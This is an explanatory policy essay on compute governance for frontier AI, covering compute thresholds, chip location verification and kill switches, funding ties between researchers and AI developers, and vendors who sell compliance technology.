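Some policy labs want to stop frontier training, others want to be able to slow it down, and others mainly want ordinary regulation to work. They can use the same compute threshold for opposite purposes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the "pause button" plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, treats 10^25 FLOP as a possible ceiling. It rejects evaluations as the main trigger because no set of tests can cover every danger. Heim and Koessler would instead use compute to select which models to test, then base the next steps on the results.

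The aim also determines how good verification has to be. Harack describes customers who want to know which model is answering them, and companies that could use one system to show compliance with several laws. Both uses would still work if verification missed an occasional violation. A halt would need much stricter verification, because one secret data centre could defeat its purpose.

The labs agree more on which tools to include than on which to trust. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, seven include on-site inspectors. Four include on-chip mechanisms, and the same four include devices outside the chip. Harack would start with the confidential-computing features of current chips, which MIRI's design avoids relying on, while Scher puts more trust in people when the project is secret. Four proposals have kill switches, including three of the four that would ban training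 above a strict limit.

Another disagreement is about how much to build before governments agree on anything. IAPS suggested that chip designers start experimenting with location checks on their own. Participants at the AViD workshop thought proof of which model is running would be a good first product because companies would want it even without a treaty. They left proof of training for later research. In that order, commercial demand may produce excellent evidence about finished models but very little about how developers trained them. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the proposals also pay more attention to chips already under supervision than to finding hidden ones.

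### Money and ties to developers

Cruz accused researchers with a common funder of shaping federal policy for that funder's benefit. The documents obtained by the Washington Examiner concern Matheny, who directed CSET before he worked in the Biden White House. There he recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets universities lend staff to the government. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan later helped design restrictions on chip exports to China, a policy Anthropic supported. Moskovitz, whose foundation funded CSET, had been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round. Matheny later joined the five-member trust that helps govern Anthropic, and was on it when RAND worked on Biden's order.

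Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He also noted that Trump has used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a grant doesn't prove that the donor gave instructions. But a donor can influence policy without giving instructions, by paying for one group of experts to be available when officials need advice.

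Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer stands to profit personally, but the charity's stake is worth more when Anthropic does well.

The critics have interests too. Cohere, whose *The Limits of Thresholds* turned Hooker's essay into advice for policymakers, develops models that such rules could cover. Nvidia sells the chips that the location bill would restrict. That bill also has support from outside the labs' usual donors and allies. Dorsey (2026) backed it in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

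### People who sell what the rules require

A group that advises on a requirement may profit if it sells a product that meets the requirement. Companies that track shipments of sensitive technology endorsed the Chip Security Act in June, as Perlo (2026) reported in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. GeoComply, which sells location-checking technology, wrote a policy report with the American Security Fund and presents it in *The Chip Security Act*. Amodo and Lucid Computing also publish arguments for verification and build equipment for it.

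The field is so small that excluding everyone with a commercial interest would exclude many of the engineers who know what works. CSET recommends separating the roles by having a trusted third party, certified by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, run the servers for location checks. The Federation of American Scientists wants research centres that take no money from developers to assess the government's tests. Sellers could still lobby for a rule under either arrangement, but they could not judge their own products.

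### Rules that nobody can meet yet

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because the chips sit inside servers, often in opaque, many-layered facilities. The House committee's version of the Act partly allows for this problem by requiring only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect, and by letting the Commerce Department choose between inspections, pings and other methods.

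The labs have given a similar warning about their own designs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early and influential paper on using chips to govern AI, describes many of its mechanisms as sketches rather than finished proposals. Such caveats are easily lost when officials turn a paper's ideas into requirements with deadlines. For example, requiring a zero-knowledge proof of frontier training would today effectively ban that training, because developers cannot yet produce such a proof.

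### Monitoring powers open to abuse

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also warns that controlling compute could concentrate power over an important technology. It recommends limiting the controls to specialised AI chips and aiming them at the largest risks, which would exempt ordinary computers. Cruz feared, more broadly, that the reporting rules in Biden's order would help the government control speech. A threshold of 10^26 operations covers few companies, but it does not limit what an administration may later ask those companies to report.

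Foreign buyers have a more immediate worry, which is that the chips could be monitored or disabled remotely. When Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips, the company responded that they contain no kill switches or backdoors. IAPS stresses that a regulator acting alone could not use timed messages for invasive monitoring, and that the messages would only let owners prove roughly where their chips are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the wording it quotes only forbids reading the law as requiring them.

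A buyer in Malaysia could accept the ping and still reasonably worry that a later American law would add a lock. IAPS's paper mentions "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip if a regulator could not confirm its location.
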